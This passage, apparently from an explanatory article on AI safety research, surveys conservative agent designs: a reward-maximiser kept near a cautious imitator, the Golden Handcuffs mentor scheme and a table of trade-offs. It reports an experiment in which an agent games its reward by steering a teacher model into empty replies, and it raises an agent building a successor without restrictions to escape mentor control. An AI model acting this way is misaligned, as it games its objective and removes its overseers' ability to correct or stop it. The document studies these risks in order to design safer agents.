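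With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used most of the budget early, on a few unlikely tokens that started a pattern of mutual silence. The base model then assigned high probability to the pattern continuing, so further silence used almost none of the budget. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it only partly established the same pattern.

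A budget of 10 nats allows any behaviour that has a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under the base model. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The agent had probably moved further from real human behaviour than its distance from the imitator suggested.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent gave an even larger share of empty replies, although its budget per token was smaller.

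The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't show that the best ways to get reward are simple in general, which the theorem also requires. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

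### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator picks "left" with probability 0.5 and "right" with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person what to do.

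As long as the true model of the person stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person (Theorem 4 of the later paper). Designers can make the true model as likely to stay in the set as they want by keeping enough models, but a larger set leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

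The remedy protects against things the person would never do, but not against things they would do very rarely. If someone has a one in a million chance of doing something terrible, an agent that always does it uses only 13.8 nats, which a budget of 20 allows. Cohen and colleagues also don't know how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Several neural networks might stand in for the set of models, but they are reluctant to recommend this when catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

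### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent cautious. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. It works as follows:

1. The agent calculates the highest value it expects to be able to achieve.
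2. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. At random times, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch. The probability of this at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000.
4. The rest of the time, the agent maximises expected reward as AIXI does.

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to bring in a mentor.

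This can stop the experiment with the card and the camera, which had a net value of about 0.5 to the agent. If the agent also sees a one in 1,000 chance that holding up the card would lead to a loss of 10,000, the expected loss rises by 10 and the experiment is no longer worthwhile.

Corollary 6 of the paper states that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does. Unlike the bound for the 2020 agent, this guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. A larger L also extends the protection beyond the first occurrence of E, so one mistake by a mentor doesn't necessarily end it.

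The price rises quickly, because each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. The paper bounds the expected number of steps at which the agent needs a mentor for safety:

```
expected steps  ≤  L / (1 − γ) · ln( 1 / w(μ) )
```

With γ = 0.99, L = 1,000 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 6.9 million steps. Protecting against events that take 10 more bits to describe would raise the bound to about 7 billion. The actual number of steps may be far lower, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether a useful compromise exists.

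The capability guarantee is stronger than the 2020 agent's because it includes a rate. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But if no mentor can reach some simply described level of performance, a large enough L stops the agent from reaching it too.

Most of the time, the agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no reason to prevent a takeover. In this way it resembles the unaware agents that let people correct their reward function. A mentor who takes over can also shut the agent down. But the agent might already have built a successor without the handcuffs, and the mentor may be unable to stop that successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open.

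### What each design gives up

| Design | Premise it drops | Main cost | Case the guarantee misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The agent plans far ahead | It can do only work that an operator can judge within an episode | The period before its model is accurate |
| Pessimistic agent | The agent maximises expected reward | It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones | A mentor completes what the agent has prepared |
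| Maximiser near a cautious imitator | The agent may choose any policy | It sometimes stops to ask, and can't stray far from human behaviour | Bad actions that people take very rarely |
| Golden Handcuffs | Experiments are cheap | It avoids good novelties, and may need mentors for a very long time | A successor without the restriction |

The last three designs rely on a mentor who knows how to act safely, though the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Knowing how to act safely is hard if the agent has already led the mentor into an unfamiliar situation.

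An agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy the performance guarantees for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, because they compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the agent and the mentor start from the same state and act separately. An agent then fails if it ends up in a permanently bad state while its mentor reaches a good one. The paper proves that its agent's average loss on this test tends to zero while the agent asks for help less and less often. However, the proof assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process and that a mentor's action in one state works almost as well in similar states, and general Bayesian agents make neither assumption.

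None of the four designs is practical to run in its general form. AIXI Labs wants to build working versions of Cohen's conservative agents on top of language models and bring them closer to full corrigibility. It thinks success is plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that seeks safety in an honest predictor with no stake in the outcome.
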